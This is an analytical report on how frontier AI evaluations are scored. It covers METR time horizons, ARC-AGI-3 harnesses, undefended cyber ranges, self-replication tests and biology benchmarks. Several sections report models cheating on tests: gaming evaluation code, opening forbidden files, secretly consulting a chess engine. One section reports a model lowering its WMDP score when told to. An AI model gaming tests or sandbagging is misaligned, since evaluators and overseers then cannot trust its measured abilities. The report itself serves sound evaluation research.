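Fitting the curve to these rates gives horizons of about 10 hours, 62 hours and 1,300 hours. The 10-hour figure is correct here. On 16-hour tasks, discarding removes 45 of the model's 60 failures and none of its successes, so the model looks nearly as good on long tasks as on short ones. The fitted curve then falls to a 50% success rate only far beyond the longest task, where there is no data to constrain it.

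The 11.3-hour figure may still be too low for Sol. A model may also cheat on tasks it could have done honestly, as Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have done on Cybench, and counting those cheats as failures understates its ability. Sol probably cheated on both tasks it could have done and tasks it couldn't. The 11.3 hours is best read as a cautious estimate of its horizon without cheating, and the 270 hours mostly as a sign that the suite had run out of tasks Sol couldn't pass, either honestly or by cheating.

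Changing the scoring rule raises Sol's horizon at least 23-fold. By comparison, when METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the largest rise among the re-tested models was 55%, for GPT-5, whose horizon went from 138 to 214 minutes.

### The verdict on AI self-improvement

METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and development and fell below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

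That seems a sensible judgement, but it is a different kind of evidence from a measurement. A trend helps predict what the next model will generally be like, but it is least useful for spotting a model that breaks the trend. The other scores came from OpenAI, which made the model. But METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, so it wasn't relying entirely on what OpenAI told it.

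METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

### When the scoring rule changes the ranking

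Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.4, though the evidence is weaker. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports a horizon of about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and 13 hours if it counts as success. Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours, falls between the two. The article is AI-generated, takes its figures from "an observer", and wrongly describes the horizon as how long a model can operate autonomously. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public chart in April 2026, but by early September its update log had no entry for Sol, which fits its policy of publishing only estimates it is confident in.

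The scoring rule matters most for models that cheat often. The choice of rule can move a model's overall success rate by at most 4 percentage points if it cheats on 4% of its runs, but by up to 60 points if it cheats on 60%. A comparison of two such models under any single rule therefore partly reflects how often each one cheats.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried to measure that directly in *CheatBench*. They tested nine agents on ten kinds of task, each with a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. An agent counts as cheating if it tries to read the file, but not if it only notices the pointer. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

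Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December with a test of the same tendency. Its press release says that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives figures for individual models. Four models appear in both projects:

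| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

CheatBench and Gray Swan's list both show Gemini and Grok cheating far more than Claude Opus 5.5, but their results for Astra differ sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 comes first on CheatBench, well ahead of every OpenAI model, while four OpenAI models rank above it on Gray Swan's list, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan's press release also doesn't quite match the news reports. The reports put GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 0.8%, while the press release gives 0.7% as the lowest rate and doesn't mention that model. The tracker's results may have changed around the launch.

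Small differences at the top of Gray Swan's list probably mean little. The test has only 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one of them would add 4 percentage points to its cheating rate.

The projects may disagree partly because their definitions differ. Gray Swan looks for models that exploit a weakness to get a good result without completing the task. Phan and colleagues also count failed attempts to cheat, and in many of their tasks they count looking at the forbidden file even if the agent never uses what it finds. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened them in its next command.

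The prompt's wording and the software the agent runs in affect cheating at least as much. In a chess test that Phan and colleagues borrowed from another researcher, Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90% of 20 games when the prompt said the aim was to measure its ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". The rate fell to 15% after they changed that sentence to ask about its ability "with other players". In another comparison, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 41.6% of the time in its developer's own harness and 96.6% of the time in a general one, while Astra's rate hardly changed. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests produced another ranking. Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs, slightly less often than GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder.

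Neither project shows how much cheating raises an ordinary benchmark score. In several CheatBench tasks, an honest agent can't pass. The jigsaw puzzle checker, for example, rejects the true number of pieces and accepts only a planted number. This is a fair way to test temptation, but it doesn't measure how many tasks a model that cheated could have solved honestly.

Overall cheating rates can also mislead when used to correct a coding score. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall rate is slightly below Grok 4.7's, but in CheatBench's software category, where the cheat is to look for the human fix in the project's history, DeepSeek cheated on 68% of tasks and Grok on 15%. Astra and GPT-6 Sol never cheated in that category. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes Claude Opus 5.5 as "the most trustworthy" based on its overall rate of 11%, yet it cheated in 62% of its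 runs on mathematical research. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they planted.

Cheating may also distort comparisons over time. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models from the same companies, and acted on fewer of those they found. If that holds for METR's tasks, counting cheats as failures penalises newer models more than older ones and could make progress look slower than it is, while counting them as successes would exaggerate progress.

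Evaluators can recover some of the missing results by rerunning the tasks on which a model cheated, with clearer rules. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their prompts, Astra's average cheating score fell from 47.4% to 2.8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%, so most of its honest results would still be missing. Evaluators can also repair the tasks, as METR did in January 2026 when it changed or removed some that were easy to exploit. Repairs work however a model responds to instructions, but they close only the loopholes that evaluators have already found.

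## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC Prize, the non-profit that makes the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, ran GPT-6 Astra on it in two harnesses. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% in a harness that treats every company's models alike and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. METR's three figures for Sol, by contrast, came from scoring one set of runs in different ways.

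### Games without instructions

ARC Prize describes the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows the model a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The model chooses one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden games, the "semi-private" set, and both of Astra's scores come from that set.

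The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful human needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model earns

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that never finishes gets nothing. Later levels count for more. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than people need, or that it matched people on some levels and failed the rest. The second is probably closer for Astra, since ARC Prize finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

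When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. By July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

### What the neutral harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages.

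OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletion of old messages with "compaction", which summarises them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize later built a second harness with these features, called Provider Adapter, alongside its Standard harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at every level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

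| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A bigger budget can't explain the difference, because every Provider Adapter run cost less than every Standard run. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

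In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With private reasoning switched off, a model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort thinks in private and loses that reasoning. But lost reasoning can't fully explain the gap between the harnesses, because Provider Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points with reasoning off, when there should be little to lose. The handling of long histories probably matters a lot too.

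Harnesses don't always make this much difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 coding tasks in several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line and going back to a year-old release each left the result within one task of the control runs. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect a small effect, but enough to detect one of 37 points.

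### Two readings of the gap

OpenAI attributes the lower score to under-elicitation. It says that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, that ChatGPT and Codex (its coding tool) work the same way, and that a harness without those features handicaps the model. It also says, in a footnote to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the two changed settings better match real-world performance and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

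The opposing reading is that the richer harness is fitted to the test. OpenAI looked for better settings because its models had done badly on this benchmark, which is how tuning to a test usually starts. ARC Prize had warned in March that people can raise scores by building human knowledge of the games into a harness, without making the model better at anything else. It planned to keep all harnesses off its official leaderboard.

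ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them. It calls only the Standard harness results an "apples-to-apples" comparison across companies. The Provider Adapter results show how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

OpenAI's launch table notes that distinction only in a footnote. It lists Astra's 99.9%, achieved with a different harness, beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage used the wrong pair. Astra scores far higher than Sol in either comparison.

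The same harness can handicap some models more than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked some features.

### Telling elicitation from tuning

Elicitation brings out an ability the model already has, while tuning to the test adds something that helps only on that test. Three checks help tell them apart: whether the gain carries over to unseen tasks, whether the harness contains information about the answers, and whether a real user would have the same help.

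OpenAI reported the effect of the two settings on public games with Sol. The gain carries over to hidden games, where ARC Prize later found a large improvement with Astra. By contrast, the chipmaker NVIDIA reports a perfect score for its AVO agent system only on the 25 public games. The Next Web describes NVIDIA's harness as taking Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but the 30.2% comes from the hidden games, so the difference doesn't measure the harness's effect. A perfect public score proves little by itself, since ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

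Gains from a harness can also transfer unevenly to new games. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the others. One, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the gain transferred to one new game but not to another. ARC Prize nonetheless cites this result as clear evidence that gains on seen games don't transfer to unseen ones.

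Retained reasoning and compaction do well on the check for information about the answers, because neither gives the model any information about a game. Notes from another player might. Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, gave a small Gemini model notes written by GPT-5.6 and reports that the model's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 37.33 to 96.42. If the notes describe the games the small model then plays, they contain the rules it was supposed to discover, and the higher score mostly measures how well it follows the notes.

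A model can also learn about a test through training. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct mapping between numbers and colours in an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark, though the prompt never mentioned it. Training on similar games would raise a model's scores in both harnesses, so comparing the two scores can't detect this effect.

The Next Web notes that Astra's richer harness relies on documented features that any developer can use. Not every published score comes from a setup that customers can use. OpenAI briefly raised Sol's score on a test of recent software flaws from 5.5% to 11.5%, and The Next Web, citing *Fortune*, says that the higher figure used a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy. The 11.5% may be a fair estimate of what the model can do, but it overstates what a customer could get.

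Together, the checks favour OpenAI's reading. The 62.7% score is far too low as a measure of the best achievable performance on these games, because Astra has reached at least 96.7% on the same hidden set at every effort level. The Standard score is still better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, since those models didn't get the same help. Neither score is much evidence about work outside the games, which ARC Prize itself describes as closed-ended and predictable.

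### Hints and partial solutions

The same checks apply to hints in dangerous-capability tests, but they can conflict. A description of a published software flaw gives away part of the answer, but, as with web search, it belongs in a test of attacks on unpatched systems because a real attacker could read it too. An attacker wouldn't normally have the partial solution code that o3 needed for its simulated network attacks, so o3's success with that code isn't a valid estimate of what it would do for an attacker.

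Some evaluators split a long task into steps and give the model the answer to each step before it starts the next. Suppose a model has an independent 60% chance of passing each of five steps. It would pass 60% of the steps with this guidance, but complete the whole task only 8% of the time without it. The 60% score helps show where a model gets stuck, but it overstates how often the model finishes the task by 52 points.

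General advice is harder to classify. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to follow the project's conventions, avoid unnecessary complexity and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the test and that the message resembles part of Astra's standing instructions in Codex. Codex users would therefore get similar help. But the footnote describing the message is attached only to Astra's scores, and a comparison with other models is fair only if they got equally good advice.

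### Picking the best of ten

Picking the best of several harnesses inflates the score even if none of them contains a hint, just as picking the luckiest of 20 prompts does. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good harnesses on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with each. The standard error of each score is about 7 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best harness will score about 61%, which is 11 points above the true rate because of luck.

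The ten scores usually aren't independent, because some tasks are easy in every harness and others are hard in every harness. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the inflation becomes

1.54 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between harnesses, picking the best one adds about 8 points instead of 11. With a correlation of 0.9, it adds about 3. If the model solves exactly the same tasks in every harness, picking the best adds nothing.

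Real harnesses also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the harnesses' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their random errors are independent. The winner will then appear about 13 points better than the average harness, but only 4 of those points are real. An evaluator who reports the winning score has elicited slightly better performance from the model but overstated that performance by 9 points.

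OpenAI's launch table gives each model's highest score at any effort level. Choosing the highest score makes little difference for Astra in the richer harness, where the average over the six levels is 98.3%, 1.6 points below the best. It could matter much more on a small test with scores near 50%. The Next Web says the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% for Astra, which matches the result at maximum effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call rerunning a test under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing".

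### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

As with prompts, the remedy is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and report its score on another. In the example with ten equal harnesses, the winner's expected score on fresh tasks falls to 50%. If one harness really is better, its advantage remains on the fresh tasks.

Setting aside 20–30% of 50 tasks for the final score, as the International Network's guide suggests, makes that score less precise. Only 10 to 15 tasks remain for it, and the standard error rises to between 13 and 16 points, which is larger than the bias that setting them aside removes. With 500 tasks, the final set would have 100 to 150 and a standard error of 4 to 5 points. An evaluator who can't add more tasks can publish the result for every configuration, as ARC Prize did for Astra, so that readers can see how far the best score is above the others.

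ARC Prize also compares scores on public and hidden games when outsiders submit their own systems. Under its testing policy, it accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score if the two results are within 15 points, so the 11-point gap due to luck in the example would pass. It's unclear which set should produce the higher score. According to the policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, but according to the March paper, they are easier. Sol's results in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, are consistent with the paper.

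Hidden tasks stay useful only while developers can't keep adjusting their systems to them. An evaluator who returns to the final set after each disappointing result is again using that set for selection. For this reason, ARC Prize tells AI companies in its policy not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback. To guard against gradual leaks, it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

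## Simulated network attacks without defenders

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that evaluators build for practice attacks. A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill, but an attack on a range takes many steps across several machines. An attack on a range therefore resembles a real intrusion more closely, but it is still easier because nobody defends the network.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most results for a range called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines in four sub-networks, according to AISI's July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model starts with access to the network and works through a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational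 technology, the computers that control industrial equipment.

### Three completions in ten attempts

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

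| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Finished Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

A few days before the May post, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 as two completions in ten. AISI doesn't explain the change, but a difference of one completion means very little with so few attempts. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten attempts is about 7% to 65%.

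Even the rise from three to six completions could be luck. If two equally good models finished nine of 20 attempts between them, a split at least that uneven would happen about 37% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it is stronger.

AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Since three of the ten Mythos attempts completed all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged about 18. The average is a poor guide to how often a model finishes, because a model that always got stuck after 22 steps would have the same average as Mythos Preview but would never take over the network.

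### What the ranges leave out

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network. AISI applied the lower-bound argument carefully here, limiting the claim to targets like the one in the test. It said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. In May, AISI described the networks as "undefended", which seems more accurate than "weakly defended".

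The April post names two missing security features, "active defenders and defensive tooling". Active defenders are people, or programs acting for them, who notice an intrusion and respond by cutting off a machine or changing passwords. Defensive tooling includes software that watches each machine for suspicious activity. Leaving out either one makes an attack easier, so the score overestimates success against a defended company. AISI hasn't published a figure for the size of this overestimate.

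AISI knew about this gap well before Mythos Preview. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticised capture-the-flag tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. In July 2026, AISI wrote that its ranges still had none. It has since compared a new range with an existing one, in what it describes as 122 runs by seven models. No post listed on AISI's blog up to the end of October 2026 is announced as a defended-range result.

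AISI also says there are "no penalties for the model for undertaking actions that would trigger security alerts". How much this matters depends on how often defenders would notice a real attack. Suppose a model finishes 30% of its attempts, and each of the 32 steps has an independent chance of setting off an alert that ends the attack. The completion rate falls to about 22% if that chance is 1%, and to about 6% if it is 5%.

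That calculation assumes the model would behave the same way if alerts had consequences. A model has no reason to avoid triggering alerts on a range where they have none, so counting the alerts it would have set off in old runs could exaggerate the correction. The only way to find out is to rerun the test with alerts that have consequences and to tell the model about them.

The simulation may also leave out irrelevant systems, although AISI doesn't list this omission. AISI's designers arrange the machines and their flaws into a chain, so a route to the end always exists, and with only about 20 machines there can't be many dead ends. A real company might have thousands of machines, most of them useless to the attacker, and possibly no route at all. This difference probably inflates the score too, but AISI doesn't report by how much.

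The model also starts inside the network, as an attacker with an employee's stolen login would. The completion rate on the range therefore overestimates the chance that a whole attack succeeds when the attacker still has to get in.

### Adding AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran the same AI attacker on several ranges with and without an AI defender. The defender could strengthen machines' security settings, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack.

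| Scenario | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Network of 6 machines | All flags captured | None captured |
| Network of 30 machines | All flags captured | None captured |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines compromised | None compromised |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines compromised | 45% fewer compromised |

The results for the first two networks come from the most effective of three defensive strategies. In the company network, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three.

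These effects are large, but they can't be used to work out how much to discount results on The Last Ones. In one of the three strategies, a single defender had complete control of every machine and started at the same moment as the attacker, which few companies could match. Sessions on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks also ended after 60 minutes, so a defender that only delayed the attacker for an hour could have appeared to stop it.

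The defenders also did two jobs, strengthening machines and monitoring for attacks. Strengthening a machine can remove the flaw that the range's designers planted, while monitoring catches an attacker who uses it. If most of the benefit came from removing flaws, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of removing them than about the effect of monitoring.

The quality of the defender also mattered. A smaller model detected the attacker in the company network ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as it had with no defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, or for CYBER RANGES, which sells the ranges used in the last two scenarios, so an independent replication would be useful.

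*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the policy research organisation RAND, also recommends that offensive cyber evaluations include active defenders rather than only passive, vulnerable systems.

Evidence from real defended systems is harder to turn into a score. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own cloud research platform and found several real ones, including a fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Models can therefore help find flaws in a defended system. But AISI's own engineers and security staff ran the search, so it is a poor guide to how often an outside attacker would succeed.

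### Budgets and harnesses

Some features of the ranges make scores too low. AISI stops each attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions and might have concluded that the models couldn't finish the range.

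A determined attacker could afford to exceed AISI's limit. In July, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost much more. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as either Claude model.

AISI has more detailed evidence on token budgets from its shorter hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that a model scoring 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million, which could be enough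 to cross a threshold.

The token limit also affects AISI's cyber time horizon, which uses an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. For the best models, the horizon rises from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is less reliable because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's May post.

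It's less clear that a larger budget would help the newest models on The Last Ones. In April, AISI said the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably have continued to. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed five models on the same range and found that three were still improving at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high one. The paper counts a model as having levelled off when a tenfold increase in tokens, at its current rate of improvement, would add less than one percentage point.

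A better harness might improve a model's results where more tokens don't. AISI uses a simple, general harness that lets the model run commands and summarises earlier work when the conversation gets too long. McFadyen and colleagues say they chose simple methods to establish a lower bound on what can be elicited, rather than to maximise each model's performance. They didn't test a specialised attack harness on The Last Ones, so the size of the downward bias from using a simple one is unknown.

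The software tells the model when the task is complete, which may push scores up instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it wasn't. They had no cyber runs without this feedback to compare. The effect is probably smaller on simulated networks, since an intruder who has taken over a network can usually tell without feedback.

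An attacker may also get more than one attempt, and later attempts can benefit from earlier ones. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target. On a defended network, a failed attempt might instead alert the staff and make the next one harder.

For a small, undefended network that the attacker can already reach, the range has few upward biases, so a completion rate of 30% or 60% is probably below the best these models could achieve. For a company with working defences, the rate is more likely to be too high. Effects in the defender experiments ranged from almost nothing to complete prevention, and nobody has tested a strong attack harness against realistic defences on The Last Ones, so even a rough correction would be a guess.

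### From component tasks to a whole chain

A similar problem arises in tests of self-replication, in which a model would copy itself onto other computers and keep the copies running without human help. AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, splits this process into simplified component tasks. AISI reports that success on such tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but it judged that models were unlikely to self-replicate in the real world.

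Those two findings are compatible. For a chain of four stages, the chance of completing everything is

P(all) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

where P(2 | 1) means the chance of passing the second stage after passing the first. Separate component tests don't measure these conditional chances. In a separate test, the evaluator sets up a clean starting point for each stage. In the full chain, the model has to continue from whatever its own earlier work has left behind, such as a half-configured machine or a password it forgot to save.

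Even if the clean starting points make no difference, a model with an independent 60% chance at each of the four stages completes the chain only 13% of the time. If the results aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from zero (if every attempt fails at least one stage) to 60% (if the same attempts succeed at every stage).

An average over components can even hide a stage that the model never passes. If a model passes each of three stages 80% of the time but never passes the fourth, it averages 60% and can't complete the chain. Passing every component at least once rules out that case, but doesn't show how likely the model is to pass them all in a row.

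Retries have the opposite effect. With three tries at each stage, the model with a 60% chance per try passes each stage about 94% of the time and the whole chain 77% of the time. If each failed try has a 20% chance of exposing the model and ending the attempt, the chain's success rate falls to 53%. Tests that reset everything after a failure can't show which case applies.

Testing the whole chain avoids this problem, but a test that almost everyone fails can't show much progress either. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which participants attempted three complete attacks, and half the participants could use AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The AI tools generally made no statistically significant difference to completion rates. But nearly all participants failed the harder attacks with or without AI,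 so the tools could have helped with many individual steps without changing the result. The models also date from 2025, before any model had finished The Last Ones.

Small gains at each step of a long chain can greatly increase the completion rate. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish about 3% of the time. A model would need about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. A test of separate steps would need thousands of attempts to reliably distinguish a 96.3% model from a 98.4% model, even though the second finishes the attack twice as often.

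## Biology: from multiple-choice questions to a laboratory trial

Most biology evaluations test an even smaller part of the real activity than cyber ranges do. Evaluators can let a model attack a practice network, but they can't let it help someone make a weapon to see whether the weapon works, so they mostly ask it questions. The answers show what the model knows, but they don't show what a person could do in a laboratory with its help, which is the concern.

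### Questions about hazardous knowledge

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues published 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the benchmark covers knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. Evaluators now use a biology set of 1,273 questions.

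Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that one with a high score isn't necessarily unsafe. It may still be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite lower-bound argument, which treats a success as informative and a failure as inconclusive, because that argument concerns what the model knows, while Li and colleagues' claim concerns whether it can give dangerous help. A right answer is fairly good evidence that the model knows that fact. Knowing such facts is probably necessary for giving dangerous help, but it isn't enough.

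A low score is reassuring only if the model tried its best and can't get the facts elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on WMDP fell by 16 points when OpenAI told it to do badly, and a model with web access can look up many of the facts it doesn't know.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that picks at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The formula for correcting a grader's mistakes also removes these lucky guesses, with a false-pass rate of 25% and no false fails. If the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, then

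k = (score − 1/4) / (3/4)

A score of 70% therefore means that the model knows about 60% of the answers.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP biology scores from 78.1% to 86.4% for four open models. Correcting for guessing lowers the lowest and highest scores to 70.8% and 81.9%, which widens the gap between them from 8 points to 11.

The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all four options. A model that can only rule out two wrong options on every question will average 50%, and the formula will estimate that it can answer a third of the questions without guessing.

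### Answers without the questions

The options can also give the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, gave three models the options from WMDP's biology set without the questions. They scored between 50.1% and 54.7%. All three were right on the same 405 items, or 31.8% of the set, whereas random guessing would have produced about 20 such items. The best of the three probably had not memorised the answers, since its training data reportedly end in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

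If a model with no relevant knowledge could score 50% this way, a score of 70% would mean that it knew only 40% of the answers, not 60%. This estimate is probably too harsh, because using the options can take real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow trick. But it might also infer that the question is about recycling and answer that question correctly. In one of the WMDP items that *Deep Ignorance* prints, the options are four claims about what a molecule does, and only one is true. A model that picks it without seeing the question has shown that it knows some biology.

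In the same study, the researchers trained a small model that scored 52.8% on the full set and 43.2% without the 405 items. Corrected for guessing, its score fell from 37% to 24%. Some of that drop must come from losing questions that were simply easy, so shortcuts probably inflated this model's corrected score by less than 13 points.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Another benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), asks about practical problems in virology laboratories and makes guessing nearly useless. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every true one and no false ones. A random guess on five statements has a 1 in 32 chance of being right.

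This rule can also understate a model's knowledge. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, answers a seven-statement question correctly only 48% of the time.

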